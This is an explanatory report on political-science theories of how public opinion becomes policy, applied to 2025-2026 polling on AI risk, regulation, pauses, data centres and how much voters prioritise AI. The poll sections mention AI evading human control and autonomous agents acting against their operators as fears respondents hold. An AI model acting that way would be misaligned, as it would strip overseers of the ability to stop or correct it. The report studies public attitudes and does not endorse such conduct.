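# Public opinion, political leaders and the choice of a safer course for AI

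## How can public opinion change the course of a technology?

A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and governments decide how freely they may do so. People who want tighter rules give many reasons, including lost jobs, harm to children and the possibility that humans lose control of the systems altogether. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) notes that the public broadly agrees with them. Governments have met their demands only in part. Some have passed binding rules, and others have mostly relied on companies' promises.

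Gaps like this exist on other issues too. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether, and how, the wishes of ordinary people become law. Campaigners would spend their money and time quite differently depending on which answer they believed.

### Opinion, salience, mobilisation and policy

Discussions of "public opinion" tend to conflate four things. Opinion is what people think about an issue. Salience is how high the issue ranks among a person's concerns when voting or acting. Mobilisation is acting on an opinion by voting, signing petitions, donating, protesting or lobbying. Policy change is what a government does in the end, and none of the other three guarantees it. Someone can want stricter rules on pesticides but rank pesticides twentieth among the country's problems and never mention them to a legislator. A government may also ban a pesticide that hardly anyone has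 heard of, because its own scientists advised it to.

Those scientists are political elites, the term political scientists use for people with direct influence on policy, such as legislators, officials, party leaders, major donors, heads of large companies and prominent experts.

For AI, the policy change in question is a safer course, meaning any binding change that lowers the risk from advanced AI. Mandatory safety standards, a slowdown, a pause or an international agreement would all count. A company's voluntary promise does not count, because the company can withdraw it, and neither does a popular law that does not lower the risk.

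### The public as a thermostat

The most hopeful account of how opinion and policy connect comes from Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*. Suppose the public has some preferred level of a policy, P\*, and the government currently supplies a level P. When pollsters ask whether the government should do more or less, the answer reflects the difference between the two:

R = P\* − P

Here R is the public's relative preference, its appetite for "more". It follows that R can change for two reasons:

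ΔR = ΔP\* − ΔP

Public demand for more of a policy can change because people come to want a higher level of it or because the government changes how much it supplies. If the government supplies more, demand for more should fall, much as a thermostat turns off the heat once the room warms up. This works even if nobody has an exact level in mind, as long as some people want more than others and they notice roughly what the government has done.

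Wlezien tested the idea on US federal spending. A long-running survey asks Americans whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various things. He calculated net support for more spending each year by subtracting the "too much" share from the "too little" share. For defence, he then related changes in net support from 1977 to 1991 to changes in appropriations and changes in how much Americans disliked the Soviet Union (his stand-in for P\*, which nobody can observe directly). Each 1% real rise in defence appropriations went with a 2.7-point fall in net support. He had only fifteen yearly observations, but the coefficient barely changed when he left out 1981 and 1982, the years when appropriations rose most.

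People responded much less to social spending. On big cities, education, the environment, health and welfare, they mostly did not react to what Congress had appropriated for each programme. They did react to the total for all five, but at 0.18 points per 1%, a fifteenth of the response for defence. Wlezien's explanation is that news about the defence budget is easy to find, unlike news about the budget for community development. He had expected the thermostat to work only where policy is clearly defined and salient.

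A poll majority for "more regulation" of a technology measures the gap between what people want and what they think they have. That majority may shrink because the government has acted, even if nobody has become less worried, so a movement that wins a modest law should expect some of its support to weaken. But a safety rule for a technical industry is much harder for outsiders to interpret than a yearly rise or fall in a budget, so the public may have little to respond to. Atkinson, Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner argue in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* that this thermostatic response is also limited to issues that divide the parties. On issues of cultural shift, they argue, opinion follows a long trend as a society's values change.

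Wlezien's regressions also show only that the public reacts to the government. They don't test whether the government reacts to the public, which is more disputed.

### Leaders, timing and organisation

In the thermostat model, people decide the preferred level for themselves. The political scientist John Zaller gave reasons to doubt this in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). On Zaller's account, most people have no settled view on most issues. They hear messages from politicians, journalists and experts, and reject those that clash with their values, but only if they follow politics closely enough to notice the clash. When polled, they answer from whatever considerations come to mind first.

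Much therefore depends on elite cues, the signals people take from a trusted leader or party about what position to hold. While the leaders of all parties agree, the people who pay most attention to politics are the most likely to share their view. Once the leaders split, these same people divide most sharply, each following their own side. Zaller found both patterns in American opinion on the Vietnam War. If he is right, a large majority in a poll on a new issue is fragile, since it may exist only because the parties have not yet taken sides. And where opinion and policy match, leaders may have persuaded the public to support what they already planned to do.

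John Kingdon was more interested in timing. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) he interviewed people in and around the US government about health and transport, and he came to picture policy-making as three streams that run mostly apart:

- **Problems.** Officials come to see some condition as a thing government ought to fix, because an indicator has worsened, say, or because of a focusing event (a sudden, visible incident that draws attention to it).
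- **Proposals.** Specialists draft and redraft solutions, often for years before anyone important wants one.
- **Politics.** The national mood shifts, elections change who holds office, and interest groups push.

Large changes become likely when the streams meet and someone is there to connect them. These windows of opportunity tend to close quickly. In Kingdon's model, public opinion is treated as mood, which is one part of one stream, so an aroused public can easily get nothing if no workable bill is ready.

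In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a large group may fail to organise for something that would benefit all its members. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a safety rule would cost each of five manufacturers $1 billion and would be worth $100 to each of 100 million people. The public would gain $10 billion, twice what the manufacturers would lose. Each manufacturer has a strong reason to hire lobbyists. But a citizen who gives up a weekend to campaign loses more than $100 worth of time, barely changes the odds, and would benefit anyway if others did the work. If every citizen therefore leaves the campaigning to others, which Olson called free riding, the public stays unorganised and the manufacturers prevail.

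Olson allowed for exceptions, such as groups that offer their members something non-members cannot get. His argument is still too strong, because people do march and donate for causes even when they will never get back what they put in. It is better read as an explanation of why diffuse interests start at a disadvantage.

### How much do average citizens count?

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) is the best-known attempt to measure whose preferences US policy follows. It covers 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favoured a specific change in federal policy. For each question, Gilens and Page estimated support among Americans at the middle of the income distribution (the "average citizen") and at the 90th percentile (the "affluent", standing in for economic elites). They also recorded which powerful interest groups were for and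 against the change, and whether it happened within four years.

Taken one at a time, all three sets of preferences predict policy. The trouble starts when all three go into the same model, so that each coefficient measures a group's pull with the other two held constant:

| Whose preferences | Coefficient alone | Coefficient with the other two held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
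| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The figure of 0.03 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With the other groups neutral, a proposal had about a 30% chance of adoption whether few average citizens wanted it or nearly all did. When support among the affluent rose from one in five to four in five, the chance went from 18% to 45%. Newspapers called the United States an oligarchy, but Gilens and Page had not used that word for their result.

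Critics first pointed out that the rich and the middle class seldom disagree. In *When do the rich win*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that the two groups want the same thing about 90% of the time, and that the rich win 53% of the time when they differ. Bashir (2015) counted 185 questions on which the groups took opposite sides. The middle class got its way on 47% of them, which is far from having no say.

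Enns (2015), in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, added that even a gap in support may make little difference. Suppose 72% of middle-income people wanted more school funding and 52% wanted a higher minimum wage, compared with 60% and 40% of the rich. Support would differ by 12 points on each policy, but both groups would put schools first, so a politician who listened only to the rich would still serve the middle's priorities. Enns called this coincidental representation. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that agreeing with a policy is different from influencing it. Enns answered in *Reconsidering the Middle* that the disputed cases made up 5.1% of the data, and that equal treatment of the middle would have changed about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004.

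Twenty outcomes is a small number, but their subjects matter. Gilens and Page list corporate regulation among the subjects on which the affluent and the average citizen disagree, and that includes limits on a powerful industry. An average across all federal policy may therefore make public opinion look more influential than it is on this subject.

Critics also dispute the statistics. Middle-income and affluent preferences correlate at 0.94 in the raw data and at 0.78 after Gilens and Page correct for survey error, so it is hard to tell statistically which group's preferences policy is following. Bashir simulated data in which average citizens had substantial influence, and in more than 20% of trials the method still produced estimates of almost none. The simulation deserves less weight than his simple count, because he kept only the small share of simulated datasets that resembled the real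 one in certain respects, and this selection itself lowers the estimates.

Enns (2026) makes a stronger case in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, mainly against Gilens's earlier work, which looked only at questions where rich and poor differed by more than 10 points. That selection combines two sets of policies with different baseline chances of adoption, which makes the poor appear less influential and the rich more influential. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups hides or reverses a pattern found within each. When Enns simulated exactly equal influence for rich and poor and applied Gilens's method, he got nearly the numbers Gilens had published. He also criticizes the 2014 model because its results depend heavily on the size of the correction for survey error, and he thinks that correction is almost certainly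 too large.

The groups' preferences are too alike for these data to show which of them policy follows, so Enns does not claim to have shown that the poor or the middle have influence. When he treated the public as a single body, public opinion and business groups both predicted policy, with no statistically clear difference between them. He also notes that an "affluent" household, at the 90th percentile, might be two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, so the data contain almost nothing about billionaires. More recently, Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Xu (2025) found that after *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court ruling that loosened limits on political spending, the top 1% of donors tripled their share of campaign contributions and legislators' votes moved towards the preferences of the wealthy, above all on fiscal bills.

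So the claim that average citizens have no influence has not held up, though nobody has shown that they have equal influence. The same data still support the finding that the American political system resists change, whoever wants it. Proposals with narrow majority support became policy about 30% of the time, and even those with 80% support did so only about 43% of the time. The affluent fare little better. By Bashir's count, changes that 80% of them favoured were adopted 52% of the time, compared with 47% for the middle class. Interest groups take advantage of this resistance, opposing proposed changes more often than they support them. A safer course for AI needs new binding law, which this bias would make harder to pass but, once passed, easier to keep.

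### When the public is watching

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different conditions, and which conditions hold depends largely on the issue's salience. E. E. Schattschneider, whose work Gilens and Page summarise, held that business groups tend to beat ordinary citizens when a conflict is narrow and few people can see it. Olson's logic then operates unchecked. Voters do not know what the legislature did, so they cannot punish it, and legislators hear only from lobbyists. When an issue ranks high with voters, information about it spreads, the public can respond to policy as the thermostat model describes, and a legislator who ignores a large majority runs a real risk of losing their seat.

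The weak result that Gilens and Page found for average citizens did not come from obscure issues. They chose questions that somebody had thought worth a national poll, and they describe these as issues of relatively high salience. But a pollster's interest in an issue is probably a poor test of its salience, since an issue can merit a survey question and still sway hardly any votes.

Higher salience has drawbacks for those who want change. As an issue gets more attention, more people hear what their party's leaders think, and if the leaders disagree, Zaller's argument implies that a broad majority will split along party lines. Attention also fades, and Kingdon would expect it to be wasted unless somebody has a proposal ready.

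AI started low on this measure. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public on AI, drew on a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries and found that respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

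## What do people believe about AI's dangers, and what do they want done?

Most people who answer polls about AI worry about it and want governments to do more, though few rank it among their top concerns. The apparent size of the majority depends heavily on the question. For example, support for halting work on more powerful AI ranges from 21% to almost two-thirds in recent American surveys, mostly because the pollsters offered different alternatives.

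### How worried are Americans?

The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, found that 73% of US adults were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. This is close to what researchers call existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. But the 73% do not all expect a catastrophe. Someone who puts the odds at one in a hundred could reasonably be "somewhat concerned" about what AI could potentially do.

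When the same people had to say which concerned them more, 52% chose humans misusing AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. So loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can reliably stop or correct them, is the main fear of only a third of Americans. Many others share it as a secondary fear. Earlier in September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

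Most US adults expect AI to harm everyday parts of life such as privacy and jobs. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports interviews with 1,330 US adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, nearly all of them the same people. Across the two waves, they were asked how AI would affect 13 areas of life over the next ten years. Medical research was the only area where more people expected a positive effect (57%) than a negative one (16%). On personal privacy, 69% expected a negative effect and 6% a positive one. For children's safety online, 61% expected a negative effect and 11% a positive one, and for jobs the gap was 58% to 12%. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79% expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade, up from 73% a year earlier.

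Whether a poll finds that most Americans think AI is bad on balance depends largely on whether it offers a middle option. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, and 53% said harm against 34% who said good. Gallup also let people answer that AI does equal amounts of each, and 52% chose that answer, while 39% said more harm and 9% said more good. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, which also offers a middle option, got 39% negative and 18% positive in the summer. The questions differ in other ways (Gallup asked about society, for instance), but many people who choose "more good" seem to do so only when they can't choose "equal".

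Worry about AI has tended to grow, though not steadily. In Gallup's polls, the share of people who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% by 2025, then rose to 39%. The equivalent share in Quinnipiac's polls rose 11 points to 55% in the year to March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). It had barely changed by September.

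*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. In the poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in the summer that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% thought it had done too much. Under Wlezien's thermostat model, that 68% should fall if the government regulates more.

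Most people do not trust AI companies to act in the government's place. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. In early 2026, 63% of registered voters also lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. Neither party has a clear lead on the issue yet. Labow reports that 23% of adults trust the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trust neither party.

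### Britain, Germany, China and elsewhere

British opinion looks much like American opinion. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) analysed a YouGov survey of 2,911 UK adults from December 2025. In that survey, 69% were more concerned than excited about future advances in AI, 19% were more excited than concerned, and 65% thought the pace was too fast. About 80% distrusted the UK government's ability to control AI.

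Stone also compared how concerned people were about various risks with how likely they thought those risks were. People rated the loss of privacy and of low-paid jobs high on both. The British were also very concerned about AI creating biological weapons or taking control of nuclear weapons, but thought these outcomes much less likely. This is a reason to read Quinnipiac's 73% cautiously, since people can be very concerned about an outcome they don't expect.

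Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that AI requires regulation, with 4 as neutral. The averages were 5.6 in China, 5.5 in the UK, 5.4 in the United States, 5.3 in Germany and Brazil, 5.1 in South Africa and 4.8 in India.

These averages are not reliable enough to rank the countries. Chinese respondents also gave higher ratings than those in any other country to every specific proposal they saw, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to a difference in how people use rating scales. In an authoritarian state, some may also hesitate to tell a pollster that something needs no regulation. In India, only 5% of the sample had little education, so the weighting counted some of those respondents as more than 17 people each. The data do support the conclusion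 that the average person in each country leans towards regulation, including in the two countries that lead AI development.

### Who worries more?

Women worry more about AI than men do. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) found that 65% of women and 47% of men were more concerned than excited about AI in a June 2026 survey of likely voters. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap in an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults, who were asked about risk alone. In that survey, 51% of women and 45% of men rated AI highly risky for society (the top two of five answers). Both sexes saw much less danger to themselves. Overall, 49% rated AI highly risky for society and 24% for them personally.

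Democrats and Republicans see similar risk in AI but differ more on its pace and regulation. Eom and colleagues found that 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans considered AI highly risky for society. But 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast, and 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had regulated too little. One explanation is that a Republican administration was in office, so Republicans who said the government had done too little were criticising their own side. President Trump had also spoken against slowing AI down, as Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) notes. The gap on pace may therefore be an early sign of the elite cues that Zaller described, though most Republicans still disagreed with their president.

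Surveys disagree about whether older or younger people are more worried about AI. The AI Policy Institute found that 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of those 65 and over. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* describes another survey in which 79% of over-65s thought AI was advancing too quickly, more than in any other age group. But in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer wave, 47% of people under 30 expected AI to affect the country negatively, compared with 30% of over-65s. AP-NORC also found that younger people were more worried, as did Eom and colleagues.

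Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the questions, since a student who uses AI every day can be excited about it and still think it will harm the country. But the Annenberg and AP-NORC surveys deserve more weight because they recruit their panels by random selection rather than relying on volunteers. Young people have also quickly become more negative about AI. In Gallup's data, the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. In late 2026, younger Americans most likely worry more about AI than older ones.

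Poorer Americans are warier of AI than richer ones. Tech Newsday reports that 56% of people in households earning under $50,000 worry about losing jobs to AI, compared with 47% in households earning more. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, support for federal funding of AI research rose from 41% among people earning under $35,000 to 59% among those earning $200,000 or more.

Lundgren and Tallberg found that support for regulating AI rises with income and education in the seven countries they surveyed. But respondents who combined high education, high income and a managerial or professional job were less inclined than others to put safety ahead of innovation. If Gilens and Page are even partly right that US policy follows the affluent, US lawmakers may be responding to a weaker preference for safety than the public holds.

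Experience with AI goes with less worry but not with much less appetite for rules. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that they expected a negative effect on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Yet 63% of heavy users thought the government had done too little to regulate it, against 71% of non-users. (Nobody can tell from this whether using AI reassures people or whether worried people avoid it.)

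### What people choose when they have alternatives

When pollsters ask people whether they support a policy, people have to imagine what would happen otherwise. On 10 and 11 June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, a research group that polls on AI policy, instead gave 1,007 likely voters a series of choices between two policies.

Three of these pairings covered the overall approach to the most advanced AI. Mandatory standards would legally require companies to take safety and security measures, including guardrails to stop AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control. With no regulation, only users would be responsible for any illegal activity. The ban would prohibit systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, which makes it an indefinite pause. Five more pairings covered who should run safety checks and whether to allow data centres, the large buildings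 full of computers that AI runs on.

| Choice between | Preferred the first | Preferred the second |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards / no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory standards / ban | 66% | 21% |
| Ban / no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Required / voluntary government review | 65% | 22% |
| Government-led / company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Local data centre with guardrails / with no AI rules | 73% | 6% |
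| Local data centre with guardrails / none allowed | 47% | 38% |
| No local data centre / one with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |

Voters as a group prefer standards to both a ban and no regulation, and they prefer a ban to no regulation. Only 21% chose a ban over standards, so at most 21% have a ban as their first choice. Yet 63% chose a ban over no regulation, so at least 63 − 21 = 42% of voters, or two-thirds of the ban's apparent supporters, preferred a ban to no regulation but did not prefer it to standards. By similar arithmetic, at least 78 + 66 − 100 = 44% of voters preferred standards to both alternatives.

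A newspaper could therefore report that six in ten voters would ban more powerful AI, or that voters reject a ban by three to one. Both headlines would be accurate but misleading. Many voters who support a ban seem to be objecting to the absence of rules, and most of them would accept a milder policy.

Other surveys also find that more Americans want to slow AI development than stop it. The Quinnipiac University Poll gave people four options for the pace of development. 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or had no opinion. In total, 77% wanted AI to go slower, but a clear majority of that group did not ask for a halt. CBS News likewise concluded that Americans want to slow development, not stop it.

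The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, published a survey with a higher figure. For Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 2,000 US adults first read descriptions of advanced AI and judged lists of possible benefits and risks. They then gave their view of several approaches one at a time. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove safety, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. Because people could support both, neither figure reveals which they would rather have. The range of results for a halt is striking when they stand side by side:

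| Survey | What people could choose instead | Support for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Nothing (support or oppose) | Just under two-thirds |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No regulation | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Slowing down, or two other options | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory standards | 21% |

Roughly a fifth to a third of Americans seem to want a halt even when offered a milder option. Bryson Gillette also found that 30% think nobody should ever develop "superhuman AI", the survey's term for superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks). This group is large enough to sustain a movement but well short of a majority.

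Opposition to local data centres is firmer than opposition to more powerful AI. When the AI Policy Institute changed the alternative to a ban from no regulation to standards, support for banning more powerful AI fell by two-thirds, from 63% to 21%. The equivalent change for local data centres reduced support for a ban by only a third, from 57% to 38%. The institute concludes that voters' clearest opposition is to data centres without rules. It also says that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans accept a local data centre with guardrails, but those figures match the question that gave people no option to refuse one. When they could refuse, fewer than half accepted.

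Safety rules for AI also don't address many of the objections to data centres, and people can oppose a data centre nearby without having any opinion on AI safety. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* reports that 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community in March 2026, with 72% citing electricity costs and 64% citing water use. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's panel, opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61% between late winter and summer, while views of AI's overall effect and of regulation hardly changed.

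Pre-emption, a federal law or order that bars states from making their own rules on a subject, was the least popular idea the AI Policy Institute tested. Only 16% of voters would bar states from regulating AI, while 50% would let states act until Congress does and another 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely. Even so, more people want the federal government to take the lead than want the states to. In the first wave of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and a third were not sure.

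### Safety against innovation

In all of these questions, respondents can easily see which side is the cautious one. Lundgren and Tallberg made this harder by using a conjoint experiment. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms developed them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. Because these features varied independently, Lundgren and Tallberg could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

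People chose proposals with a safety aim about 12 percentage points more often than those with an innovation aim, a gap roughly four times as large as those for the other two features. This average understates the preference, because in about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same aim, so the choice could not show a preference between safety and innovation. Where the aims differed, the gap was about 12 ÷ 0.57 = 21 points, which means that people chose the safety proposal roughly 60% of the time.

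That is a clear majority, but much smaller than the majorities in ordinary polls. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News survey in which 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach and 2 in 10 favoured rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The experiment probably better reflects how people would react to real bills, which combine several features and are seldom labelled "careful". But every proposal in it was a form of regulation, so it cannot show how many people would prefer no regulation.

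The results also varied by country. The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the United States. Chinese respondents leaned towards safety too, but the result was not statistically significant. Respondents in Germany, the UK, Brazil, India and South Africa preferred international rules to national ones. In the two countries whose agreement would matter most, support was weaker: Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. Coordinating with allies on standards also drew less support than any of the domestic safety measures in the AI Policy Institute's survey, at 55%.

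### How far to trust the numbers

Many of these surveys use opt-in panels of people who volunteered to take surveys online. YouGov (2026) explains in a note on its own method that a pollster can select and weight volunteers to match the population on traits such as age, education and past vote. But weighting cannot correct for traits that nobody measured, and people who fill in online surveys for rewards may well be unusually comfortable with technology. The margin of error these polls report covers only random error, so the polls look more precise than they are.

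Volunteers may also not read the questions carefully. Lundgren and Tallberg hid an instruction to select only "Radio" and "TikTok" in a question about news sources. About 39% of all respondents failed to do so, as did 43% of American respondents. These failures matter less than they might, because the preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed.

Randomly recruited samples provide a better check. AP-NORC and Annenberg recruit their panels randomly, and Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) describes dialling random telephone numbers for a July survey. All three find large majorities who are worried or want more regulation, so opt-in panels did not create those majorities. The choice of panel may matter much more for differences between subgroups, such as the young and the old.

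Agree/disagree questions cause a different problem, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they see, particularly when it sounds reasonable. The AI Policy Institute's highest figures all come from this format: 86% agreed that the most powerful AI should have a guaranteed off switch, 84% that the risk of losing control is serious and Congress should ensure that someone addresses it, and 82% that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. When the institute made people choose between options, support for oversight ranged from 62% to 78%. The statement about losing control makes two claims, so a person who accepts the risk but distrusts Congress has no good answer. The statement about AI smarter than humans is close to the ban that only 21% chose over standards.

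In Bryson Gillette's survey, people who work in AI supported heavily regulated development more than any other approach listed, but 52% of them supported unrestricted development. Both approaches had majority support, so some respondents must have endorsed both.

Several sponsors also have a cause to promote. For the *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), published by the campaign group Demand Progress, Bullfinch Group asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous", giving nuclear weapons and blackmail among the examples. It is hard to see how an informed person could answer no, yet only 63% said yes, because 20% said they were unsure. Sponsors probably have more influence by choosing which questions to ask and which results to headline than by inflating any single number. Pollsters without a cause get results at least as strong. In the Quinnipiac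 University Poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if it slows development, and 9% opposed it.

"Don't know" options show how many opinions are weakly held. Almost everyone answered Quinnipiac's question about human survival, but a third of Annenberg's respondents were unsure which level of government should lead on regulation, and 30% were unsure how AI would affect competition with China. According to Zaller's account of opinion, many of those who do answer are making up their answers on the spot.

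Opinions on AI's overall effect do not look like random guesses. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same people twice, four months apart, and the correlation between their two answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect consistency and 0 none. Their answers about how often they used AI, which is a matter of fact, were hardly more consistent (0.66), although their habits may have changed between interviews.

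The most serious weakness is that respondents give up nothing by agreeing that AI should develop more slowly, and "slower development" is too vague to picture. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop AI that matches human experts, while at most 64% called any one risk a good reason not to. Asking about a specific loss, such as a delayed cancer treatment, would be a harder test of support for strict rules, and the results might look different.

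The British survey comes closest to such a test. Stone gave people a choice between strong laws to make AI safe and trusting companies to innovate responsibly, and 85% chose the laws. The statement about trusting companies was easy to reject. But the two sides were only seven points apart on whether the National Health Service should share patients' data with technology companies to improve its services. On that question, caution meant giving up a benefit people could picture.

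## Why do so few people who fear AI treat it as a priority?

To show how people rank AI against everything else they want from government, a poll has to ask about other issues too. The American magazine *The Argument* did this in a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues. 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but did not list AI as a top issue.

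About 812 voters thought extinction likely, and about 60 of them, or 7%, put AI in their top two. Among the 2,196 voters who did not think extinction likely, about 120, or 5%, did so. (The published figures are whole percentages, so the 7% could be anything from 4% to 11%.) Expecting extinction therefore seems to make little difference to whether someone treats AI as a priority, and many of the voters who do prioritise it must have other reasons.

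"Don't care" is too strong, because the 752 include anyone who ranked AI third. The apparent size of the gap also depends on how the pollster asks about priorities.

### How pollsters measure salience

The hardest test for a new issue is an open question, which people answer in their own words. Every month Gallup asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People can name several problems. Interviewers for Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026) put the question by telephone to 1,200 randomly chosen adults in July. Gallup sorts the answers into categories, and the closest to AI is "advancement of computers/technology". In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, that category was at 1% in April 2026, less than 0.5% from May to July, and 1% again in August and September, so the latest rise is probably noise. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership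 and 13% named inflation.

How pollsters group answers also affects how important an issue looks. In April 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked voters to name the top issue in their own words, and 29% said the economy, 12% Iran, 10% foreign policy and 3% war. Together, the last three would be a close second at 25%, but separately each is far behind the economy. Similarly, someone who fears AI might answer "jobs" or "electricity bills", and the pollster would count that answer under another heading.

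A list reminds people of issues they would not have thought of, but if they can choose only one or two, AI has to displace another issue. Asking people to rate each issue removes that limit. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults from 8 to 12 October, in which 35% counted AI among the most important issues for their vote. The figures were 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran. These five shares add up to 337%, so the average person counted more than three of the five issues among the most important.

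| Survey (2026) | What people did | AI | Economy or cost of living |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September | Named the country's top problems in their own words | 1% (all computing and technology) | 13% (inflation) |
| *The Argument*, May–June | Picked two top issues | 6% | – |
| AP-NORC, October | Said which issues were among the most important to their vote | 35% | 85% (economy) |

Health care shows how much the polling method matters. Only 3% named it in Gallup's open question in September. *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026) reports that 50% of registered voters called it "extremely important" to their vote a month later, when Gallup asked them to rate various issues. A low share on an open question can therefore coexist with wide concern, so the 1% for technology does not prove indifference to AI. The 35% for AI in October does not mean that a third of the electorate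 will vote on it, and it is not a rise from 6% in June, because the questions were different. AI's rank is more informative than its percentage, and AI ranked well below the economy in both autumn surveys.

### Do people who say "likely" mean it?

One possible explanation is that many of the 27% do not really expect extinction. The best evidence for this is more than three years old. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 US adults online, partly to check a recent YouGov survey. YouGov had asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, without specifying a period, and 17% said very likely and 27% somewhat likely. Rethink Priorities specified a period, used a different scale, and estimated that 9% of adults thought extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22% within 50 years, so a modest change to the question halved YouGov's combined figure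 of 44%.

Rethink Priorities also asked people for the single most likely cause of human extinction. Nuclear war was chosen by 42% and AI by 4%, behind climate change, asteroids and pandemics. So of the 22% who took extinction from AI seriously, about four-fifths or more thought another cause was more likely. Rethink Priorities warned that some answers might be pseudo-opinions, which Zaller thought people make up on the spot.

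Some people may also call extinction likely to express a general dislike of AI. *What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 survey of 403 Americans that covered 16 concerns, from low-quality AI content to superintelligence. People who worried more about any one concern tended to worry more about all the others, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half the variation in their answers.

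Some evidence points the other way. When Rethink Priorities asked people to guess what share of Americans thought extinction within 10 years at least moderately likely, the average guess was 18%, twice the share who said so themselves. People may hide a belief that would make them look unhinged but readily attribute it to others, or they may simply be bad at guessing. Weakly held beliefs probably account for part of the 27%, but nobody has measured how much.

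### A distant danger

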